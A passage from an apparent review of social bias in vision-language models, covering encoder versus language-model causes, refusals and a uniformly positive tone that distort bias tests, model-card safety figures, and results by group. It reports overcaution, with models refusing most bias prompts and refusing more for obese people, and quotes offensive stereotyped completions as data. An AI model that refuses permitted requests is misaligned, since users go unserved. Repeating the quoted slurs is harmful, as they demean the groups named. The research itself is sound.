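In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA, InstructBLIP and several other models questions such as whether a photo showed a female firefighter, then changed the gender in the question. While each model processed the changed question, they partly replaced the values in one layer with those from the original question and measured how much the answer shifted. In most of the models, the biggest shifts came from replacing values in layers of the language model.

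This result favours the language model by design, because only the question changed. The encoder processes the picture without the question, so its values should be identical both times and replacing them should have no effect. The effect was close to zero for InstructBLIP's encoder. But in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the encoder layers appeared to account for about a third of the total change, which is hard to explain and casts some doubt on the measurements.

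The researchers also weakened six layers of LLaVA to see whether the most sensitive ones contributed most to bias. The correlation between sensitivity and contribution was only 0.33, and weakening the second most sensitive layer barely changed the bias score. They conclude that their method shows where a replacement shifts the answer, not how bias arises.

These three studies used object detection, gender recognition and yes-or-no questions. *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to free text because it tests captions. It attributes bias to the language model's priors and adjusts a model's attention so that the picture has more influence on the words. On one dataset, this raised LLaVA's score from 0.67 to almost 1. The paper interprets a score near 1 as fair, but its formula gives 1 to captions with the wrong gender and 0 to those with the right one. By that formula, LLaVA got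 gender wrong more often after the adjustment. If the formula is written the wrong way round, LLaVA became better at naming people's gender. The score leaves out captions that do not mention gender and does not measure how negative a caption is.

None of these experiments settles which part makes descriptions of people more negative. Howard and colleagues' results suggest that the language model is only part of the cause, since the vision-language models shared only some of its disparities.

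A more direct test would be to train several models with the same language model, connector, instructions and encoder architecture, changing only the encoder's training data. Researchers could then score the models' descriptions of matched sets of pictures. If the gaps between groups changed, the encoder's training data would be a cause. If they stayed the same, developers would do better to work on the language model.

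## Safety training and refusals

Safety training may keep the language model from writing unpleasant words even if an encoder places some faces close to those words. This protection may be weaker for pictures than for text. Safety training can also make a model refuse requests, which distorts the results of bias tests.

Safety training on text may not fully carry over to images. Suppose a developer trains a model mostly on written requests and rates answers lower when they stereotype blind people. This makes the model less likely to write "burden" after "blind person". But a photograph of a man with a white cane doesn't contain the phrase "blind person". The language model may recognise that he is blind but represent this differently from the written phrase. The stereotype it learned in pretraining could then affect its answer more than the safety training does.

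If this hypothesis is right, safety training should reduce bias less with pictures than with text:

difference = (T₀ − T₁) − (P₀ − P₁)

Testing whether safety training reduces bias less with pictures than with text requires bias scores for both, before and after training. If the score falls from 0.40 to 0.10 with text but only from 0.42 to 0.30 with pictures, the reductions are 0.30 and 0.12, a difference of 0.18. The final scores alone aren't enough, because the model might have had the same gap before training. *Melange* and *Edu-MMBias* tested only finished models, so the best evidence for the hypothesis comes from research on harmful requests, not on bias.

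### Harmful requests before and after vision training

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024), researchers trained Llama-2-Chat 7B, a language model with safety training, to handle images. As this training went on, the model complied with harmful written requests more often, even though the training data were safe. For example, the version with vision wrote malicious code that the original model had refused to write. Its score on a helpfulness test hardly changed, so the training had not just made the model worse overall.

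The requests were in text, so the model had become less safe even without a picture. This differs from the problem in the hypothesis because the model had become less cautious in general. Such a loss of caution could help explain why a vision-language model shows more bias than the language model inside it, as Howard and colleagues found for several models. It is a poor explanation for the results in *Melange*, where the same model did worse with pictures than with text. Further training on harmless text might also weaken a model's caution, in which case the pictures would not be the cause.

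### How a picture changes the model's internal state

Other researchers have looked at the vectors inside the language model, known as hidden states. For *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), they compared the hidden states of three models for five kinds of input:

- a written request alone
- the request with a written caption
- the request with the original picture
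- the request with a blank picture
- the request with random visual noise

In a plot of the hidden states on two axes chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible, the two text-only inputs fell in one region and the three inputs with a picture in another. The separation was clearer for one set of requests than for the other. The caption fell with the text even though it described the picture, and the blank picture fell with the real pictures. The inputs were therefore separated more by their form than by their content.

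The researchers argue that safety training works less well in the region where the model represents inputs with pictures, because the language model was trained to be cautious using text. The plots alone can't establish this. A picture adds many vectors to the input, so some separation between inputs with and without pictures is expected, and that separation need not make a model less safe. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers 17 open models, provides some evidence that behaviour changes too. It reports that even a blank picture can affect whether a model refuses a request.

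Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that changed the distance between models' vectors for pictures and their vectors for words. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) first found that models with a larger distance were more likely to respond unsafely to harmful requests. It then reduced the distance during pretraining, and the language model's safety training remained effective without new safety examples. Combining this method with existing protections improved some of them by up to 18.2%.

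Safety training may also steer a model's output away from harmful associations without removing them from the model. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier analyses suggesting that this happens when models are trained on pairs of better and worse responses. If so, an input that weakens the steering could make the associations reappear in the output.

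All this fits the hypothesis, but a model that refuses to write malicious code may still make biased assumptions, such as that a blind man is helpless. Li and colleagues do apply the hypothesis to bias. They say GPT-4o showed stronger preferences with pictures because images bypass the safeguards it learned from text, but they did not test this explanation. GPT-4o's results in *BiasDora* suggest the opposite, because its toxic language appeared mostly in text, where its safety training should have worked best.

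### Tests that lose most of their answers

A model that refuses a request produces no biased text, so it can score well on a bias test without treating people fairly. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* reports a manual check of how often five models refused 300 random prompts from each of four bias tests. One of the tests, SBBench, combines images of several people with questions such as who is more intelligent. Another, Pairs, is Fraser and Kiritchenko's collection, which includes the pictures of people in hospital scrubs.

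| Model | SBBench | ModScan | VLA-gender | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90% | 94% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80% | 61% | 86% | 41% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 80% | 63% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 49% | 97% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 98% | 98% | 81% |

The researchers' claim that the problem is especially serious for commercial models holds only for Claude. GPT-5 averages 70% across the four tests, which is within the three open models' range of 67 to 77%.

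These rates probably include some abstentions. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if they could not use it to compare groups, so the count may include correct answers such as "the picture does not show who is more intelligent". High rates are therefore not necessarily a fault in the models, but they leave few answers to analyse. At a refusal rate of 98%, only six of the 300 prompts produce a usable answer.

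A simple formula shows how much the missing answers can matter:

full average = (1 − r) · a + r · u

Here r is the share of prompts that the model refuses, a is the average bias or toxicity score of its answers, and u is the average score that the missing answers would have had. Because u is unknown and can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average over all prompts is uncertain by up to r. A refusal rate of 5% leaves an uncertainty of 0.05, which is acceptable for most studies. At 98%, the remaining answers provide almost no information about the model. Counting each refusal as unbiased means assuming that u is zero.

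The researchers avoided refusals by no longer asking about the person in the picture. They had models write stories, explain terms such as "linear algebra", and answer exam questions for users who attached their photograph. None of the five models refused any of the prompts the researchers checked, but the stories still differed with the user's apparent gender and race.

The new test avoids missing answers by measuring how a model treats a user whose face it has seen. It does not show what the model would have written about the person in a picture if it had not refused. According to the same paper, plain requests to describe a picture also avoid refusals. Refusals are therefore a bigger problem for tests that ask about people's jobs or intelligence than for tests of ordinary image descriptions.

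In the same study, commercial models had lower average bias scores than open ones for stories, but the researchers conclude that safety training alone does not explain the differences. Google also gave its open Gemma 3 models safety training, yet the 12-billion-parameter version had the third-highest gender score of all 20 models, while the 27-billion-parameter version had the fifth-lowest. The researchers suggest that commercial developers may do better because they keep monitoring and updating their models after release, but had no data to test this.

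### Unequal refusals

Refusals distort a comparison between groups more if a model refuses more often for one group than for another. Howard and colleagues found such a difference when they asked GPT-4o for five keywords describing the characteristics of people in their matched pictures. The model refused 4 to 6% of the time when the picture showed an obese person, about five times its rate for people with other physiques.

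Howard and colleagues say that these refusals explain at least part of GPT-4o's low toxicity gaps. A rate of 5% sounds too small to matter, but each set of pictures that varies physique and gender includes an obese man and an obese woman. If GPT-4o refuses each of them 5% of the time, independently, then

1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

so nearly one set in ten lacks an answer about at least one obese person. If the missing answers would have been highly toxic, leaving them out could lower the 90th percentile of the gap considerably. If they would have been harmless, it would hardly change.

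Howard and colleagues suggest that a filter may be blocking toxic answers after GPT-4o writes them, which would mean that the prejudice is still in the model. GPT-4o might instead have learned to treat questions about an obese person's characteristics as sensitive and to decline them before writing anything offensive. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about GPT-4o for outsiders to determine which explanation is correct.

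The refusals are unfair to obese people whatever the cause. Suppose a service that uses such a model to describe photographs to blind people fails to describe 5% of the pictures of obese people and 1% of the others. The service works less well for one group, even if it insults nobody. A developer who blocks toxic answers about obese people may therefore reduce the disparity in toxicity while increasing the disparity in refusals. To detect this, a study needs to report both toxicity and refusals separately for each group.

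Caution can also lower a model's score. *REVAL* rewards refusals in its toxicity test, but in its test of how well models perceive pictures, some open models did better than commercial ones on questions about people's race, age and gender. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the commercial models' safety training, which makes their answers more conservative.

### Uniformly positive tone

A model can also avoid negative text by being pleasant about everything. Li and colleagues noticed this in a part of *Edu-MMBias* that imitates a psychological test of unconscious feelings. They showed each model a picture of a student, followed by a meaningless grey texture, and told it to judge only the texture. The model called the texture pleasant or unpleasant and stated its confidence, which the researchers combined into a score s between 0 and 1. They compared two groups of students with the index

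index = 1/2 + 1/2 · (average s for group A − average s for group B)

An index of 0.5 means that both groups had the same effect on the model's judgement.

GPT-5.2 and LLaVA-OneVision gave high scores whichever student they were shown. Li and colleagues call this a "positivity shield" and argue that safety training suppresses open negativity without removing the underlying differences. LLaVA-v1.6, which they describe as less constrained, gave scores close to neutral.

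Such a tone can hide a difference between groups, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose a model's average score is 0.60 after pictures of group A and 0.50 after pictures of group B, which gives an index of 0.55. If safety training adds 0.35 to both, the averages become 0.95 and 0.85, and the index is still 0.55. A researcher who counted only negative answers might find none for either group and conclude that the model was fair. If training instead raises the averages to 1.00 and 0.98, the index falls to 0.51, but partly because scores can't go above 1.00.

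A kind tone is also a poor guide to how a model will act. In the grey-texture test, the models with a positive tone used warmer language about students with poor health or low socio-economic status. But when the models in the study had to choose between equally qualified students for a recommendation, most treated good health as a sign of academic potential.

It is less certain that safety training causes the positive tone, because the models differ in many other ways and Li and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after safety training. They classify LLaVA-OneVision as highly aligned, but the study of refusals lists another version of it among the models whose developers report no explicit safety measures.

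Whatever its cause, this tone could affect comparisons between image descriptions and text completions. Words like "calm" and "confident" raise the sentiment score of a paragraph about a blind man at a bus stop, but a one-word completion is too short to include such additions.

### What developers publish

Developers test their models' safety before release, and some report results for text and images separately. Google DeepMind does this in its model cards, which are short documents on each model's design and test results. The table gives figures from the cards for Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026). Each number is the percentage-point change in policy violations compared with an older model, so a negative number is an improvement.

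| Model | Compared with | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −21.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | 0.0 |

The list on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page also includes a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, with a card dated October 13, 2026.

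The table shows changes in violation rates, not the rates themselves, so it can't be used to tell whether Gemini models are safer with text or with images. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same violation rate for images as its predecessor, but that rate could be 1% or 20%. Only the result for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gives any indication of the rate. Its violations with images fell by 21.7 percentage points, so the older model must have broken the rules in at least 21.7% of the image tests. The drop for text was much smaller, perhaps because the older model was already safer with text or because the text problems were harder to fix.

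Test results can't be added up across model generations, because Google DeepMind keeps revising the tests and warns against comparing results between model cards. Its staff review the flagged answers, and they found that those behind the worse results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious.

Refusals also make these results harder to interpret. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, text violations fell by 0.4 points while unjustified refusals rose by 1.1 points, so the small improvement may come partly from the model refusing more often. Violations in languages other than English rose by 5.4 points, much more than the change for either text or images in the same model card.

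None of the four cards gives a separate score for bias or toxicity in these tests, which measure whether an answer breaks Google's safety policies. If those policies resemble the ones for Gemma 4, hate speech and harassment would count as violations, but the cards combine all violations into one figure and do not break it down by social group. A description that politely assumes a blind man cannot live alone would probably not count as a violation.

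## Which groups are affected

Google DeepMind's model cards do not show which groups a model treats worst. Several academic studies report results by group, but they rank the groups differently because they measure different things. For example, offensive completions are most common for sexual orientation and disability, while models are most likely to guess about people who differ in age or appearance.

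The table compares word completions in *BiasDora* with what models wrote about pictures, mostly in *BiasDora* and the experiments of Howard and colleagues. The last column gives an assessment of how strong the evidence is.

| Dimension | Word completions | Text about pictures | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | Over 20% toxic with most templates | Often negative, rarely toxic | Moderate for text, weak for pictures |
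| Body size and appearance | Often negative, with insults about weight | Most toxic text about obese people | Strong for obesity |
| Age | Hardly any toxicity, some negative words | Few words about competence for old people | Moderate |
| Sexual orientation | Highest toxicity | Mostly low scores | Weak for pictures, which often do not show it |
| Religion | Some toxicity | Mostly low scores | Weak for pictures, which often do not show it |
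| Gender | Little toxicity | Different stereotypes for men and women | Strong for stereotypes, weak for toxicity |
| Race | High bias ratings | Most toxic text about Black people | Moderate |
| Nationality | Fewer negative words than for most dimensions, but some severe insults | Bias ratings vary with the instruction | Weak |
| Social class | Some toxicity, against both rich and poor people | Few results | Weak |

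Most of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the table is more useful for deciding which groups to test than for judging how current models write about them.

### Disability

In *BiasDora*, over 20% of GPT-4o's and Llama 3's associations about disability counted as toxic with most of the text templates. Only sexual orientation had a higher share. GPT-4o linked "demented person" with "dangerous", and Llama 3 linked "psychotic kid" with "killer". Disability was also prominent among the negative associations in GPT-4o's image descriptions, but those associations had low toxicity.

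Part of this difference may arise because some disabilities are hard to show in a picture. A wheelchair or a white cane is easy to see, but dementia and psychosis are not, which is why Rezaei and colleagues left mental conditions out of *Melange*. Several of the worst text completions were about mental illness, and descriptors such as "psychotic kid" raise the text scores by themselves.

A single score for disability can hide differences between disabled people. In *VIGNETTE*, Raj and colleagues showed three open models portraits of two people and asked which person fitted a word such as "capable" or "immoral". The models often judged wheelchair users favourably on ability, but they consistently stereotyped blind people, particularly on morality and status.

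Raj and colleagues also tested newer models on 100 pairs of pictures of people cooking. Gemini 3 Pro very often chose blind people as the better candidate. Both Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B rarely chose people with Down syndrome. The 100 pairs covered dozens of identities, so each result depends on very few choices.

Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between two equally qualified students who differed in health, a related trait. The severity of its bias was 0.045 with written descriptions and 0.128 with pictures. If it never refused to choose, these scores mean it chose one kind of student about 55% of the time with text and 63% with pictures. The result with pictures only just reached statistical significance.

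### Body size and appearance

Physical appearance and sexual orientation had the most negative word completions in *BiasDora*. GPT-4o linked "fat person" with "gluttonous" and "ugly", and Llama linked "skinny person" with "skeleton". The overall severity of these associations is less clear, because Raj and colleagues write both that GPT-4o, acting as the judge, rated many of its own associations about appearance as extremely biased and that the ratings for appearance were mostly slight.

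The evidence from pictures is clearer. Howard and colleagues examined the matched sets of pictures with the largest gaps in toxicity. In the sets that varied physique and gender, the picture that led to the most toxic text showed an obese person 60 to 80% of the time, depending on the model. Two of the ten pictures in each set show an obese person, so the figure would be 20% if body size made no difference.

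To find out which words were involved, the researchers gave each word w a score for each group:

s(w) = log₂ [(n(w) / N) / (n′(w) / N′)]

Here n(w) is how many times the word appears in a model's text about the group, N is the total number of words in that text, and n′(w) and N′ are the same counts for the text about all other groups. The researchers kept words with a score above 1, which the model used more than twice as often for the group as for the others. GPT-4 then picked out the words that could reinforce a stereotype.

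The lists for obese men and women include "ugly", "depressed", "unmotivated", "lazy" and "unsociable". GPT-4o's words for obese men are milder, such as "shy" and "misunderstood".

Words on the lists may be rare. The researchers required only ten uses, and each open model gave about 76,000 responses about obese men in the sets that varied physique and gender, so a word could make the list by appearing in one response in 7,600. The lists are also incomplete. In a check on 300 words, GPT-4 found only 29% of those that human raters considered stereotypical or offensive.

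Howard and colleagues also counted words related to competence, using a list from social psychology. All five open models used the fewest of these words for obese and old people. This comparison uses averages, so it shows a more widespread difference than the toxicity results, which come from the most extreme cases.

The models had to describe each person in five keywords, which may explain part of this result. A model that uses two keywords for "overweight" and "heavyset" has only three left for words like "skilled". GPT-4o differed, using the fewest competence words for tattooed men in most occupations.

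The format cannot explain the results for numerical ratings. The researchers asked the models to rate people from 1 to 10 on job performance, competence, friendliness and first impression at an interview. Obese people tended to get lower ratings on all four, while most other groups differed little. However, when the pictures varied physique and race, three of the five models tended to offer obese people relatively high salaries.

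Results were worse for obese people on toxicity, competence words and ratings, and a single scoring error could not easily explain all three. The evidence of bias is more consistent for obese people than for any other group.

### Age

Completions about age had almost no toxicity in *BiasDora*, but some were still negative. Llama linked "old person" with "dying" and "lonely". Completions about young people included "lazy" for millennials and "rebellious" for teenage boys.

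When given pictures of old men, the models Howard and colleagues tested described them with words like "grumpy", "cantankerous" and "forgetful", but also "wise". Some models suggested lower salaries for young people than for other groups.

Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, compared age directly with other traits. They generated 500 faces of people who varied in age, body type, ethnicity and gender, then made about 50 edited versions of each, for a total of 25,000 images. Six open models had to choose between 25 pairs of descriptions, such as "competent" or "incompetent" and "wealthy" or "poor". The researchers asked each question 12 times, varying the order of the options and the random seed. They measured the influence of a trait such as age by its variation strength:

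VS = (1/25) Σᵢ SD(φᵢ)

φᵢ is how often a model chose the favourable description for each group on question i. SD is the standard deviation across the groups, and the formula averages it over the 25 questions.

The average across models was 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. (The paper's introduction swaps the figures for age and body type.) These numbers are hard to compare directly because the study had three age groups but only two genders. The table converts them into the average difference between the most and least favoured groups, with a range where that difference also depends on the other groups' scores.

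| Trait | Number of groups | Variation strength | Difference in favourable choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3 | 0.075 | 16 to 18 percentage points |
| Body type | 3 | 0.069 | 15 to 17 percentage points |
| Ethnicity | 5 | 0.038 | 8 to 12 percentage points |
| Gender | 2 | 0.030 | 6 percentage points |

Age and body type clearly matter more than ethnicity and gender in this test, but it is uncertain which of the two matters most. Body type had more influence than age in three of the six models. Kolli and colleagues report that elderly and obese people got less favourable judgements, which agrees with the results for competence words.

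The study has some weaknesses as evidence about age. The edited pictures keep the same face and change one feature at a time, but the comparison between ages uses different faces. The image generator may have given older people sterner expressions, although the researchers asked for neutral ones. Variation strength also includes differences that reflect facts about the world. For example, one question asks whether the person owns or rents their home, and older people are more likely to own theirs. The models also had to judge people by their appearance and could not answer "cannot tell", so the results do not show how often they would volunteer such judgements in a description.

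### Sexual orientation and religion

The word completions were more toxic for sexual orientation than for any other dimension, and GPT-4o scored worse than Llama with every template. GPT-4o linked "trans" with "catastrophe", and Llama linked "gay" with "insane".

But GPT-4o, acting as the judge, rated most associations about sexual orientation as unbiased when the sentence described the group in the plural. GPT-4o may have been too lenient, or the toxicity classifier may have reacted to words such as "gay" in the sentence.

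Image descriptions mostly had low scores for sexual orientation, except in GPT-4o's first associations with a picture. This is weak evidence of fairness, because a picture rarely shows whether someone is gay. If the image generator adds a rainbow flag, the model describing the picture can recognise the group, but the picture already contains a stereotype.

Religious bias is also hard to measure with images. In the text task, GPT-4o linked "Jew" with "thief", and Llama linked "Muslim" with "jihadist". In image descriptions, GPT-4o's bias ratings were relatively low for religion. In *Melange*, seven models identified people's religion correctly in 84.8% of cases, the lowest rate of any dimension but far above the 50% expected from guessing. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the image generator must have added visible signs such as headwear. The test therefore measures reactions to people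 with visible signs of their religion, which many believers don't have.

The models in *VIGNETTE* were more likely to say that Sikhs, Muslims and Jains were struggling with an activity when they were paired with a Christian or Jewish person. The results were less clear when the models chose people for roles. Raj and colleagues describe Muslims as less preferred in one section and favourably rated in another, and report both high and low selection rates for Sikhs.

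### Gender

Gender and nationality had the smallest shares of negative word completions in *BiasDora*. Toxicity for gender was minimal, and the main exception, 16% in LLaVA's image descriptions, may come from only a few words.

There is better evidence that models write about men and women differently. Howard and colleagues found the highest flirtation scores for pictures of women. When the pictures varied in physique, most models' text scored highest for young, skinny and tattooed women. BakLLaVA's text about these women scored particularly high even when the pictures showed them working as dentists, cashiers or drivers. The keywords for these women may well have been compliments, but compliments are out of place in a description of someone at work.

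The researchers also found several toxic responses from BakLLaVA about White women in technical jobs, such as technical writing. They noticed these while reading examples and did not count them, so it is unclear whether the pattern is general.

Gender had little effect when models judged people or chose between them. It had the smallest variation strength in *StylisticBias*. In *Edu-MMBias*, the severity of GPT-4o's gender bias in choices between students rose from 0.018 with text to 0.060 with pictures, but neither figure was statistically significant.

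### Race and nationality

Word completions about race included some of the most degrading associations in *BiasDora*. Llama linked "dark-skinned person" with "slave", and GPT-4o produced "oppressor" and "evil" for white people. For nationality, Llama linked "Iraqi" with "terrorist", and GPT-4o linked "Colombian" with "kidnapper" and "Mexican" with "villain". Raj and colleagues picked these examples because they were striking. Completions about nationality were less often negative than those about most other dimensions.

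The models wrote the most toxic text about pictures of Black people. In the matched sets that varied race and gender, Howard and colleagues found that pictures of a Black man or woman accounted for 40 to 50% of the most toxic responses in all five open models. Two of the 12 pictures in each set show a Black person, so the expected share is 17%. Some of the excess may come from the toxicity classifier, which sometimes flagged harmless sentences that mentioned both a Black person and a weapon.

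The researchers write that all five models also produced the most toxic content for Black people in real photographs. Their figures clearly support this for BakLLaVA and LLaVA-7b. For BakLLaVA, the 90th percentile of toxicity was 0.25 for Black men and 0.22 for Black women, compared with 0.14 to 0.17 for the other groups. But for LLaVA-13b, the value was 0.11 for Black people, Asian people and Indian women. For LLaVA-Gemma, only Black men had a higher value than everyone else.

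More toxic text was not associated with lower ratings. BakLLaVA gave Black people some of its highest scores for job performance and competence, and White people its lowest. Unexpectedly, every model with usable answers offered Indian women below-average salaries.

When Li and colleagues replaced text with pictures, GPT-4o's choices between students changed most for race. The severity score for racial bias rose from 0.009 to 0.187. If GPT-4o never refused to choose, these scores would mean that it favoured students of one race 51% of the time with text and 69% with pictures. The scores do not show which race benefited.

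Ethnicity had much less influence in *StylisticBias*, perhaps because the models judged one person at a time. Marcuzzi and colleagues found in text-only tests that models show stronger preferences when comparing two people.

In *VIGNETTE*, Llama 3.2 chose British, Scottish, European and Hispanic people for roles more often when it saw pictures, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people more often with text alone. Across the three models in the study, however, Asian and Indonesian people were chosen more often with pictures than Caucasian, Brazilian and Egyptian people were. In a further test with real photographs of people cooking or programming, Llama 3.2 rarely chose Black people but consistently favoured Indian people.

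Middle Eastern people have received less attention, although Girrbach and colleagues found that they had the most disproportionate share of web captions with crime-related words. Two LLaVA models used words related to terrorism unusually often for Middle Eastern people, and one listed "terrorist" as a keyword for a person in a picture. GPT-4o linked Middle Eastern men with bandits. These examples fit the pattern in the captions, but nobody has tested whether the captions caused them.

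### Social class

The word completions included insults for both rich and poor people. Llama linked a person on welfare with "parasite", "landlord" with "tyrant", and "rich brat" with "trash". GPT-4o linked "trash collector" with "foul". GPT-4o, which also served as the judge, rated most associations about social class as slightly to moderately biased.

Studies using pictures found conflicting results on social class. In *VIGNETTE*, the models judged doctors and professors favourably on many traits, judged beggars unfavourably, and rarely chose plumbers for roles. Yet most models in *Edu-MMBias* preferred poorer students when they had to choose between two candidates. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because training data contain many stories about people overcoming hardship. GPT-4o's preferences by social class were stronger with pictures (severity 0.154) than with text (0.063).

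Clothing may be a more important cue than a person's actual wealth. In *StylisticBias*, models judged the same person less favourably in worn-out clothes, and this effect was larger than the benefit of business clothes. A model might therefore judge someone in a torn coat unfavourably but still recommend a student whose profile suggests poverty. This is only a possible explanation for the conflict, because the tasks are very different.

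### Why *Melange* ranks the dimensions differently

In *Melange*, models had the highest fairness ratios for race and religion and generally the lowest for age and appearance. In the word completions, however, age had almost no toxicity and religion had some. Both results can hold because a model can guess freely about people of different ages, which lowers its fairness ratio, without using an offensive word.

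The questions also differ between dimensions. One question about race asks whether a European or a Black man was trying to buy drugs, while one about age asks whether a high school student or an older adult is out of touch with modern times. Safety training would discourage a model from answering the question about drugs, but the question about age sounds harmless, so a model may pick the older person. A low fairness ratio for age may therefore reflect questions that models are less likely to avoid, as well as stronger stereotypes.

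Rezaei and colleagues found a similar order in models of different sizes from the same family. They take this as a sign that the order comes from the family's image encoder and alignment procedure. But every model answered the same questions, so differences between the questions could also produce a similar order across models.

How well models recognise a trait does not explain the ranking either. Age and appearance both had low fairness ratios, but the seven models in the recognition test identified age correctly 98.7% of the time and appearance 89.4%. Race and religion both had high ratios, with recognition rates of 93.8% and 84.8%.

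### Combinations of traits

Results for race alone or gender alone can miss stereotypes about specific combinations of the two. Howard and colleagues found that models used "low-income" and "inner-city" unusually often for both Black men and Black women. But "rapper", "marijuana" and "jail" were typical of text about Black men, while "sassy", "bossy" and "busty" were typical of text about Black women. Some models described Asian men as "nerdy" and Asian women as "submissive".

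Toxicity scores barely register these differences. One way to test for a combined effect is to compare the racial gap among women with the racial gap among men:

combined effect = [t(Black women) − t(White women)] − [t(Black men) − t(White men)]

Here t is the toxicity of the text about each group. For BakLLaVA's 90th percentiles on real photographs, the result is (0.22 − 0.15) − (0.25 − 0.16) = −0.02. For LLaVA-7b it is 0.01. The racial gap in toxicity is therefore nearly the same for men and women in both models, although the stereotyped words are very different.

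Models can also describe the same feature differently depending on a person's race or ethnicity. GPT-4o used words such as "gang" and "criminal" for tattooed Black and Latino people. It used some similar words for tattooed White people, but also "individualistic" and "edgy". Because GPT-4o wrote fewer responses than the open models, the researchers included words that appeared as few as three times, which makes these lists less reliable.

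Kolli and colleagues found similar effects when they changed one feature of a face. Adding several piercings made models choose favourable descriptions 2.3 percentage points less often for men but 1.1 points more often for women. An average across men and women would be close to zero and hide both effects.

Clothes had a larger influence. Smart casual clothes increased favourable choices by 8.2 points for young people and 17.3 points for elderly people. Business clothes increased them by 9.4 points for thin people and 16.7 points for obese people. Groups that receive fewer favourable choices at first may gain more because they have more room for improvement. The clothing pictures also showed the whole body, while the originals showed only the head and shoulders, so part of the change may not be due to clothes.

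### Positive stereotypes

Some stereotypes sound like praise. The models that Howard and colleagues tested used "studious", "conscientious", "prodigy", "quiet" and "reserved" unusually often for young Asian people. They used words like "princess" and "goddess" for skinny women, and both "sage" and "grumpy" for old men.

Such words can still do harm because they push people into certain roles and count against those who do not fit. A manager who reads that an Asian candidate is quiet and studious may consider her for a technical job but not to lead a team.

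Positive and negative stereotypes can also apply to the same group. The models in *VIGNETTE* judged attractive people to be high in agency (the ability to act and take charge) but low in morality. They also chose attractive people more often for roles, even though they tended to say these people were struggling with the activity in the picture. Averaging over all the questions would hide most of these differences.

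It is unclear whether pictures lead to more positive stereotypes than words do. In *BiasDora*, Raj and colleagues focused on negative associations, and Howard and colleagues made word lists only for text about pictures. Applying the same word score to text completions about named groups would allow a comparison.

A model that describes a group favorably in one respect may not do so in general. Although "studious" and "conscientious" were typical words for young Asian people, the open models used relatively few competence words for Asian people in the sets that varied race and gender.
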